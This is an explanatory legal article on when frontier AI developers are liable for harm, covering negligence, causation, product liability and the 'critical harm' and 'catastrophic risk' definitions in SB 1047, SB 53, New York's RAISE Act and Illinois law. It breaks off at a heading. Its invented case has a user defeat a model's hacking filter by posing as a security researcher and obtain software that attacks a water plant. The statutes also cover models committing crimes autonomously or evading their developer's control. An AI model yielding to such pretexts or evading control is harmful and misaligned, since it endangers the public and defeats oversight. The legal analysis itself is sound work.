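# Liability of Frontier AI Developers: Critical-Harm Definitions and Exemptions for Publicly Available Information

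## How an AI developer becomes legally responsible for harm

Liability law determines when a frontier AI developer, a company that trains powerful general-purpose AI models, is legally responsible for harm that its models cause or help someone else cause. In the United States, most of this law is still tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever wronged them and recover money. Since 2024, state legislators and advocacy groups have also drafted statutes that define a very large harm, under names such as "critical harm", "catastrophic harm" or "catastrophic risk", and attach a legal consequence to it. A few have passed. Depending on the text, the definition can impose a duty on the developer or protect it from a lawsuit.

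A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more computing operations than a threshold set by law, usually 10^26. The developer is the company that trained the model, a deployer is a business that builds a product or service on it, and a user is the person who makes the request. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the "weights").

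### An invented case

Suppose that a developer called Corvane offers a frontier model through its website. Two months before release, Corvane's testers reported that the filter against hacking requests failed when a user posed as a security researcher. A fix would have taken three weeks, but Corvane released the model on schedule without one. Dunn, who cannot program and holds a grudge against the regional water utility, poses as a researcher and gets the model to write software that disrupts chemical dosing at the utility's plant. Forty people fall ill, including a resident named Ruiz, and the water corrodes pipes across the region. The injuries and property damage total $600 million. A bakery with undamaged pipes closes for a week because it has no clean water.

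Dunn goes to prison and has no money. Ruiz sues Corvane.

### Duty, breach and damage

Ruiz's natural claim against Corvane is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The details differ between states, and California's are the most useful to know because most of the suits against OpenAI that he lists were filed in California courts. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction, Ruiz must prove that Corvane was negligent, that she suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The judge must first decide whether Corvane owed her a duty of care.

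California law imposes a general duty of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. So it does not matter that Ruiz never used the model or signed a contract. Corvane has a better argument, because California courts also hold that a defendant has no duty to protect people from a third party's conduct unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, such as the one between a university and its students. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

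Ruiz would reply that Corvane did more than stand by. The rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger does not apply where the defendant put the stranger in peril. The law is unsettled on whether releasing a model counts as creating the peril. Ramakrishnan points out that courts deciding whether a duty exists have often shielded ordinary commerce, for example by ruling that car dealers do not have to check whether their customers hold a valid licence, and a judge might treat a general-purpose model the same way. The testers' report does not help Ruiz much here, because the judge decides on duty by considering the general category of conduct and leaves the particular facts to the jury.

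Duty also limits the kinds of damage a plaintiff can recover for. Ruiz can ordinarily claim for physical illness and the utility for ruined pipes, but the bakery lost only income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* of 2019, the state's supreme court held that a defendant had a duty to guard against injury to people and property but not against purely economic loss, so the bakery probably cannot recover its losses. Ramakrishnan regards this as a real gap for AI, since a model that defrauds a consumer may cause only economic loss. He wants courts to widen the duty where a model behaves in a way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

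Next comes breach. For companies that design or supply products, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* has jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of the safety measures. Some scholars compress this into a formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives while noting that it is contested. A defendant is negligent if

P × L > B,

where P is the probability of the harm, L the size of the loss and B the burden of the precaution. Say that the three-week delay would have cost Corvane $3 million and would have prevented an attack like Dunn's. If the chance of such an attack was one in a hundred, the expected loss was $6 million and Corvane was careless. If it was one in a thousand, the expected loss was $600,000 and the release was reasonable. The whole verdict can turn on a probability that nobody has measured.

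Showing that every rival released models with the same weakness would not clear Corvane of liability. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of due care, even though tugs commonly sailed without one, because the receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, conclude from this case that courts measure care by reasonable practice, not merely by common practice. They add that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, may therefore carry legal weight even where no regulator enforces them.

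Ruiz still has to prove all this, and the company holds the evidence. The invented case includes a damning report, but a real plaintiff might spend years finding one, or settle for little because she can't. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, or acts much as a criminal would, a jury should be allowed to find the developer careless from that behavior alone. Judges would have to adopt this rule before it became part of negligence law for AI.

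### But-for causation and the "substantial factor" test

A careless defendant is liable only if the carelessness caused the harm. Under the usual but-for test, conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California instead uses the term "substantial factor," which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. The instruction's optional last sentence adds the but-for test by stating that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A judge may err by leaving that sentence out.

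"Conduct" here means the careless conduct, so Ruiz has to compare what happened with what would have happened if Corvane had fixed the filter, not if Corvane had never existed. If Dunn would have obtained working software anyway, from another model or a hired hacker, Ruiz loses. Some developers make the same argument about information already on the public web. Ruiz must show that the careless conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If there is a 50 percent chance that Dunn would have managed without the model, the judge must direct a verdict for Corvane instead of sending the case to the jury, however careless the release was.

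The substantial factor test differs from the but-for test only when two forces operate at the same time and each would have caused the harm by itself. Suppose a second attacker, acting independently of Dunn, strikes the same plant in the same hour with software that would have done all the damage alone. Each attacker could truthfully argue that the harm would have happened without him, so neither would be liable under the but-for test. California does not apply the but-for test in such cases. The exception does not cover a hacker whom Dunn could have hired but didn't, because that hacker never acted.

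California courts treat even a very minor contribution as a substantial factor if it did cause harm, and exclude only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor. Dunn's guilt is therefore not, by itself, a defense to Ruiz's claim. Ramakrishnan also cites a 2025 California statute that bars defendants from raising the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

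### When the user's crime breaks the chain

Corvane's remaining argument on causation is that Dunn's crime was a superseding cause, an act by someone else that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts once treated any deliberate crime as a superseding cause almost automatically. The modern California rule, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), puts the burden of proof on the defendant, so Corvane must prove this defense rather than Ruiz having to disprove it. Corvane must show that a third party committed a crime or intentional wrong, that this came after Corvane's own conduct, and that Corvane neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of act.

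A further rule comes from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law that California courts follow on this point. A third party's act, even a crime, does not free the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that act is the very hazard that makes the defendant negligent. This rule closely fits Ruiz's case. Developers install filters against hacking requests because some users will ask for help with hacking, so a developer with such a filter would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a user like Dunn. Ramakrishnan observes that severe misuse is among the main risks that developers have publicly pledged to reduce. Those pledges make the "unforeseeable" defence awkward for the whole industry. Similarly, under the New Jersey Courts' model instruction, reasonably foreseeable acts of third persons do not relieve a negligent defendant of liability.

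The defence might still succeed in some cases. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it into bypassing its safeguards, breaks the chain of causation. It argues that this should work only for sophisticated jailbreaks of well-defended models, which would exclude simply posing as a researcher. *Operational Agency* (2026), using examples of copyright infringement, concludes that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but that the developer may still be partly liable for carelessly making a tool so easy to exploit.

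*Acting with AI* (2026) raises a more basic doubt: a language model's output is probabilistic, so a developer cannot predict which error a given prompt will produce, and courts that call the harm "foreseeable" are, in the paper's view, labelling it after the fact. The objection is persuasive where a model invents a false fact or an agent takes an unexpected series of steps. It is less persuasive against Ruiz, because the California test concerns the type of act, not the exact words on Dunn's screen.

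Kierans and colleagues would go further and apply a rule from nuclear power to AI developers, under which operators stay liable for harm caused by third parties if security was inadequate. The comparison better supports a policy proposal than a claim about current tort law, because American nuclear liability rests on a special statute that caps what operators pay.

### If the model is a product

Ruiz might prefer to sue under product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product. She would first have to show that the model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a template state bill that would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

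The law recognises three kinds of defect, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) lists as manufacturing defects, defective design, and insufficient instructions or warnings. Ruiz would claim defective design, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) lets her establish under either of two tests. She can show that the model performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the jury can weigh the risks of the design against its benefits. Courts reserve the consumer test for products that people know well enough from everyday experience to expect a minimum level of safety, and probably few people have settled expectations about how well a chatbot resists a determined liar. Under the risk-benefit test, once Ruiz shows that the design caused her injury during a foreseeable use or misuse, Corvane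 has to prove that the design was not defective.

That shift in the burden of proof helps the plaintiff more than the label "strict" does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how strict product liability began as a way to spare plaintiffs from proving fault but has drifted back toward negligence for design and warnings. One California court wrote that strict liability and negligence claims "merge" in design cases.

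Dunn's crime matters less in strict product liability, where misuse is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. In *Collins v. Navistar*, a 2013 case about a man who threw concrete at a truck's windshield, the court held that the superseding-cause instruction does not apply to a claim for defective design. Corvane would try to distinguish that case, with some justification. The court stressed that the thrower had not exploited the windshield's weakness, whereas Dunn did exploit the weakness in the filter.

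Product liability also generally applies only if someone sold or distributed the product commercially. Ramakrishnan notes that it would therefore miss harm from models that a developer uses only internally, from stolen weights, and from many open-weight releases. Negligence covers harm from all of these sources.

### Liability without fault

Under full strict liability, Ruiz would have to prove causation and damage but nothing about the filter, the testers or the three weeks. Corvane would pay even if it had done everything right. Common law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and courts have generally refused to extend it to sellers of dangerous things. In the standard example, the danger comes from misusing guns, not from selling them. The newest Restatement also excludes activities in common use, so the rule would become harder to apply as more companies build models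 with the same dangerous abilities.

Ramakrishnan thinks that a general rule of strict liability for misuse would also produce absurd results. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can rob a digital wallet, and another that merely sends e-mail efficiently, which helps someone spread malware. Few people would make the developer pay in either case. He also imagines a university that carelessly retrains its copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, the university is at fault, and a developer that had to pay anyway might stop supplying universities.

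Defenders of strict liability, including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, favor a narrower rule that covers only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. That rule avoids the problem in the e-mail example, but somebody still has to decide which harms are extreme enough to qualify, and a legislature can do that more readily than a court.

### Damages, penalties and duties to disclose

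Ruiz is claiming damages, which compensate the person the defendant hurt. A civil penalty is money that a public official sues for and the state keeps, in an amount set or limited by statute. Ruiz would receive none of it, however large it was. A victim can usually sue under a statute only if it contains a private right of action, as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots does. Otherwise, she has to rely on ordinary tort law.

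A duty to disclose differs from a duty to take care. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, require safety frameworks and incident reports. California's legislature also wrote in its act's findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, went further and referred to a developer's "duty to take reasonable care", as quoted in another Lawfare article. If Corvane had published an honest account of its weak filter and released the model anyway, it could have met a duty to disclose while breaching its duty of care. Conversely, a careful developer that files a report late may owe a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

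### Three jobs for a definition of harm

A statute can use a definition of very large harm to trigger a duty, grant immunity or impose strict liability. Developers usually receive immunity in exchange for meeting conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes it as a "carrot" that developers earn through measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. The resulting liability shield bars claims against developers that comply.

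Suppose a statute sets its threshold at $1 billion of damage. Dunn's attack, which caused $600 million, is below that threshold. If the legislature then widens the definition by lowering the threshold to $500 million, the definition covers the attack.

| What the definition does | A text of this type | Effect of the lower threshold on Corvane and Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a duty | California's SB 1047 | Corvane must also guard against attacks of this size, and the state can act if it fails to |
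| Grants immunity | Illinois's SB 3444 | Ruiz loses her claim if Corvane met the conditions of the shield |
| Imposes strict liability | The ARCH Act, a model bill | Ruiz no longer has to prove that Corvane was careless |

A broader definition of critical harm burdens the developer when a bill uses it to decide where a duty or strict liability applies, but protects the developer when the bill uses it to grant immunity. A company can therefore consistently favour a broad definition in one bill and a narrow one in another. Readers who compare only the dollar figures in two bills can misjudge which is stricter.

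Many of these definitions also contain a public-availability exemption, which excludes harm or risk when people could have obtained the model's information from another public source. Narrowing the definition this way relieves the developer of a duty or of strict liability in some texts, but it can expose the developer to lawsuits in a text that grants immunity.

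## California's SB 1047: critical harm as the trigger for a duty of care

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the state Senate gave its final approval a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so developers never owed the duties in it. But later bills in New York and Illinois adopted its central term, "critical harm", and in September 2026 negotiators in the US Senate took up a similar duty of care for developers.

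The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as some very expensive fine-tuned versions of them (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). The developer of a covered model would have had to take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A wider definition of critical harm would therefore have broadened the developer's duty under this bill.

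### Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and "other grave harms"

The definition first covers the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. Property damage alone does not qualify under this clause, however large it is. A radiological device that hurt nobody but left a business district uninhabitable for years would fall outside the clause, although the catch-all at the end of the definition might cover it.

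A cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage can be a critical harm even if nobody is hurt. The target must be critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in the state. The model must also have conducted the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it, so a general explanation of how hackers work would not count. Dunn's invented attack on the water utility probably qualifies. Corvane could object that its model wrote software rather than instructions, but a program consists of precise instructions for a machine.

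The word "damage" is harder to apply because the bill does not define it. In Dunn's attack, the injuries and ruined pipes alone exceed $500 million. If an attacker instead shut down a port for two weeks without breaking anything, nearly all of the loss would be lost income. Plaintiffs usually cannot recover such losses under California negligence law, so the state would have to persuade a court that they counted as damage.

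The next clause also requires mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and it applies to a model that acts with limited human oversight. The model's conduct must have led to death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and must be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence count, along with soliciting or abetting them. A court would therefore have to decide what it means for software to act with intent. The June 2024 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyzes, avoided this problem by referring to a human "with the requisite mental state". The final text omitted those words, so a developer could have argued that a model without a mental state cannot meet the test.

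The last category is a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". Courts tend to interpret a phrase like this based on the examples before it. A judge might have included the radiological device and excluded a stock-market crash, but a developer deciding what to test for could not have been sure.

### Three terms the drafters left open

The $500 million figure was in the bill by March 2024 and remained through every amendment. The bill does not explain the amount. It would have risen each year with consumer prices starting in 2026.

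SB 1047 did not specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties." Casualties ordinarily include the injured as well as the dead, so the forty people who fell ill in Dunn's attack might or might not be enough. The missing number matters less than it would in a law triggered by the number of actual victims, because SB 1047 was mostly concerned with risk before release. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent poses a risk of a thousand deaths as well as of ten, so its developer would have had to take precautions on any sensible reading of the term.

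The bill sets no threshold for "materially enabled", which is a more serious gap. Correcting the spelling in a terrorist's notes would not meet the standard and supplying a missing step in a synthesis would, but the bill does not specify how much help between those two cases is enough. A judge could have read "materially" as broadly as California's tort courts read "substantial factor", or required a greater contribution from the model. Two further exclusions also depend on "materially". The first covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to cause the harm. The second covers harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

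### Information an ordinary person could find

The broadest exemption covers public information. Harm that comes from information in a model's output is not critical harm if that information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model or a derivative of one. The developer then has no duty under the bill to prevent that harm.

This exemption applies only to information a model provides. It would not have protected a developer whose model broke into a power company's network by itself, even if hacking manuals were available on the web. A developer also could not have cited a rival's covered model as the alternative source of the information, but it could have cited a smaller model, because models below the cost threshold are not covered. The exemption would therefore have expanded as smaller models improved, without any amendment to the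 bill.

The exemption applies most clearly to information that an ordinary search returns. For example, if a model tells a user which household products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and a search engine returns the same warning on its first page, the exemption applies even if the model was quicker.

Suppose instead that the information comes from a virology paper that anyone can download but only trained virologists can understand. The developer is exempt if "accessible" means that an ordinary person can obtain the paper, but not if it means that the person can also understand the information in it. The words "by an ordinary person" favor the second reading, since they would add little if public availability were enough. The developer could reasonably reply that the legislature would have written "understandable" if it had meant that.

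The exemption is even harder to apply when a model combines scattered public facts, which is also where a strong model is likely to help an attacker most. If a model gathers forty facts from forty public sources, discards the wrong ones and arranges the rest into a working procedure, the developer would argue that every fact was public. The Attorney General would argue that nobody had published the procedure. The state seems to have the better argument, because the exemption depends on the information that the model outputs, and the user received a procedure. But the bill has no rule on whether to judge an output as a whole or piece by piece, and it does not assign the burden of proof.

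The exemption differs from but-for causation, which depends on whether this particular attacker would have caused the harm anyway. The exemption instead uses an ordinary person as the standard. If Dunn had been a trained virologist who could read the paper unaided, Corvane might have won on causation and still failed to qualify for the exemption. If the information had been one search away but Dunn would never have looked for it, Corvane would have been exempt under SB 1047 even though Dunn would not have caused the harm without its model.

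The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a different test in the bill's March version. That version asked developers to look for a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. This test measures uplift, the improvement a model makes to a person's performance of a harmful task. It deals better with the virology paper and the forty facts, because it can cover a model that makes the task much easier even if the information was already public. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to measure how difficult the task is with and without the model.

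### Reasonable care and the four factors

The developer's duty of reasonable care began before training, when it had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy that duty if they worked, identify tests for the risk of critical harm, and account for how others might modify the model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to be able to shut down the models it controlled.

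A separate clause prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This prohibition depended on the risk, not the developer's effort, so a company that tested conscientiously but underestimated the risk could in principle have violated it.

In judging whether a developer had used reasonable care, a court was to consider four things, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
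- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

Corvane would do well on this list for investigation, because its testers found and reported the weak filter. But it managed a known risk badly by releasing the model anyway, and if the protocol required a fix before release, it also failed to follow the protocol. Proof that rivals released equally weak filters would help Corvane but would not settle the matter, much as in ordinary negligence.

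Developers were already subject to California's general duty of ordinary care, which the Senate Judiciary Committee lists among existing laws. SB 1047 would have added a public enforcer who could act before anyone was hurt, and documentation requirements that might have given a plaintiff like Ruiz evidence she would otherwise struggle to get. Corvane would have had to publish a redacted protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and keep its test results for as long as the model was available plus five years.

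### What the Attorney General could recover

In the enrolled text of SB 1047, the figure of $500 million in damage is part of the definition of the harm that a developer must take care to avoid. It is not a threshold for liability, although news reports and commentary often described it as one. A different section sets the conditions for a civil penalty. The Attorney General could seek one for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, in any amount, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

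Suppose Dunn's software had failed after ruining a single $40,000 pump. If Corvane had released the model with an unreasonable risk of a far larger attack, it would still have violated the bill, and the violation would have harmed property. The maximum penalty would have been the same as for the full $600 million disaster. The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction before any attack, because the injunction clause does not require harm. A developer that had met its duties and released a model whose risk was reasonable at the time would not have been liable just because $600 million of damage followed.

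The bill capped the penalty at a share of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing.

| Computing cost of training | Cap for a first violation (10%) | Cap for a later violation (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

These sums are small beside the harms in the definition. Fixing the filter would have cost Corvane $3 million. If the chance of an attack was one in a hundred and the company expected to pay only a $10 million penalty, its expected penalty was $100,000. Even for a model that cost $1 billion to train, it would have been $1 million. A company that cared only about the penalty would have skipped the fix. If the company also expected to pay the $600 million in damages, the same one percent chance would add $6 million, which is more than the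 fix would have cost.

The bill would have let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, with no cap tied to computing cost. The June draft provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text lists only "monetary damages", so it is less clear who would have received them. Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund.

The bill gave victims no private right of action, so Ruiz could not have sued under it, but it preserved her ordinary negligence claim. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed, so a violation might have helped her prove that claim. The bill would also have barred Corvane from using its terms of service to shift liability under the bill to its customers, and it would have let a court disregard a corporate structure that the company had set up to avoid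 paying.

### How the bill changed between March and August

The March version relied more on developers' judgment and exposed them to harsher penalties. It had no cost threshold and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with any model likely to perform as well as one trained at that scale. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could rule them out was exempt from most of the other duties. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the system, and a court could have ordered a developer to delete a model and its weights.

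By June the bill included the $100 million threshold. The Assembly's privacy committee removed developers' option to exempt a model from most of the duties by certifying it, and required outside audits from 2028. Developers still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard of conduct that judges can assess using generations of negligence cases. "Assurance" had sounded like a promise about the result. Legislators also removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance. They lowered the caps on penalties by basing them on the cost of computing power alone, instead of the full cost of developing the model excluding labor.

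Other changes disadvantaged developers. Annual audits moved up to 2026. The June draft counted autonomous conduct only if it amounted to a "serious or violent felony", a category that ordinarily excludes grand theft in California. The August text covered any Penal Code crime requiring at least gross negligence, so an AI agent that stole $500 million from bank accounts would now clearly cause critical harm. Both committee analyses describe injunctions and damages as available only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but the final text applies that condition to the civil penalty and not to injunctions.

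### The arguments and the veto

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Their case rested partly on developers' own statements. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that these companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The committee added that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and called them "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. If that is right, the bill would have cost little for companies that were following those procedures and kept others from saving money by skipping what they had claimed to do.

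The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than a single state, should regulate risks to national security. Anthropic first objected that the bill allowed enforcement before any harm had happened, but after the August amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other critics wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models, or feared that the duties would discourage companies from releasing model weights.

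The strongest objection was that developers would have had to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable" without an accepted test of how likely their model was to help cause a catastrophe. Negligence law requires everyone to make this kind of judgment, but drivers and surgeons can consult a long record of accidents, and developers had no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The four factors would have reduced this problem by letting a court look mainly at the quality of a developer's process. They would have helped less with the prohibition on release, which depended on the risk itself.

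Newsom gave different reasons when he vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 selected models by cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He agreed that developers should have safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

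Governor Newsom's veto message rightly noted that small models may also be dangerous, but that is a reason for a broader law, which SB 1047 would have left the state free to pass. His complaint that the bill burdened even basic uses of AI is partly fair, because every developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol and pay for audits, whatever its customers used the model for. However, the bill would have banned release only where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and a model that can help someone build a weapon poses that risk even if most people use it to draft e-mail. The message did not object to the four kinds of critical harm, the $500 million figure or the exemption for public information. SB 53, the frontier-model law California passed in 2025, relied on disclosure instead of a duty of care.

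### The Senate's draft duty of care

Two years after SB 1047, US senators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on September 11 in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The federal government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. A follow-up Reuters story, published by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary might be given the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

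The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that nobody had published a text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Without a text, we cannot compare the draft's definition with SB 1047's clause by clause or know whether the draft exempted public information.

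The senators' descriptions suggest they had not settled the definition. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratories to test for sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Under Cruz's version, the law would not cover Dunn's attack on the water utility, so Corvane would owe no federal duty to guard against it.

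A broad definition might partly benefit developers, because the draft would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. If the same list of risks determined both the federal duty and the preemption of state law, each added risk would give developers a new federal obligation and free them from a state one. Rozen's sources did not explain whether preemption would cover ordinary negligence suits. That could matter more to someone like Ruiz than the duty itself, because a federal duty that only the government enforces would not compensate her for losing her claim.

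By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Senate Democrats are now debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026). Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reported on November 23 that Van Hollen, the Maryland senator challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised legislation that would hold developers liable for their products and the risks they create. As of early December 2026, the duty of care is still only a proposal. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse,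 so supporters of the duty would then have to start again in the new Senate.

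## California, New York and Illinois: catastrophic risk as the trigger for disclosure

Three states have passed laws on frontier models ahead of Congress, and none of those laws contains SB 1047's duty of care. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York replaced the first text of its RAISE Act with one that largely copies California's law. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard because developers will run the same models in all three states.

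The California, New York and Illinois laws require developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents. A broader definition of catastrophic risk therefore gives developers more to assess and disclose, but it does not bar them from releasing a model or require them to compensate anyone.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

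- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Property can be intangible, so stolen money probably counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not. A radiological device that hurts nobody but destroys $2 billion worth of buildings now qualifies, whereas SB 1047's weapons clause required mass casualties. However,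 the new definition has no catch-all for other grave harms.

In the hypothetical, Dunn's attack on the water utility made forty people ill and caused $600 million of damage, which is below both thresholds. Even an attack ten times larger would probably fall outside the definition, because Dunn ran it himself using software that Corvane's model wrote, and the definition covers help to a human attacker only for the four kinds of weapon. If he had given an AI agent one instruction and left it to act alone, the agent's attack might have qualified. SB 1047 covered attacks by an agent and attacks by a person using a model's help.

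The words "single incident" leave another gap. A model that takes $2,000 from each of a million bank accounts over a year has stolen $2 billion, but its developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

### What changes when the law defines a risk

SB 1047 defined a harm and would have required developers to take care not to create an unreasonable risk of it. The newer laws include the risk in the definition itself. A model can pose a catastrophic risk without having hurt anyone, and a disaster that kills 200 people does not prove that such a risk existed if nobody could have foreseen it. Developers therefore have to estimate in advance whether a model meets the definition.

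The laws do not specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose Corvane's testers see a one in 10,000 chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10,

which is below 50. But the threshold of 50 applies to the harm that would follow if the attack happened, not to the average, so this is a catastrophic risk if a chance of one in 10,000 is "material". California mostly leaves that judgment to developers, who must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies with identical models could set different thresholds and both comply.

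Size determines which developers owe the main duties. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must publish its plans for catastrophic risk even if it believes its models pose none. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what those plans must cover.

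### What developers must publish and report

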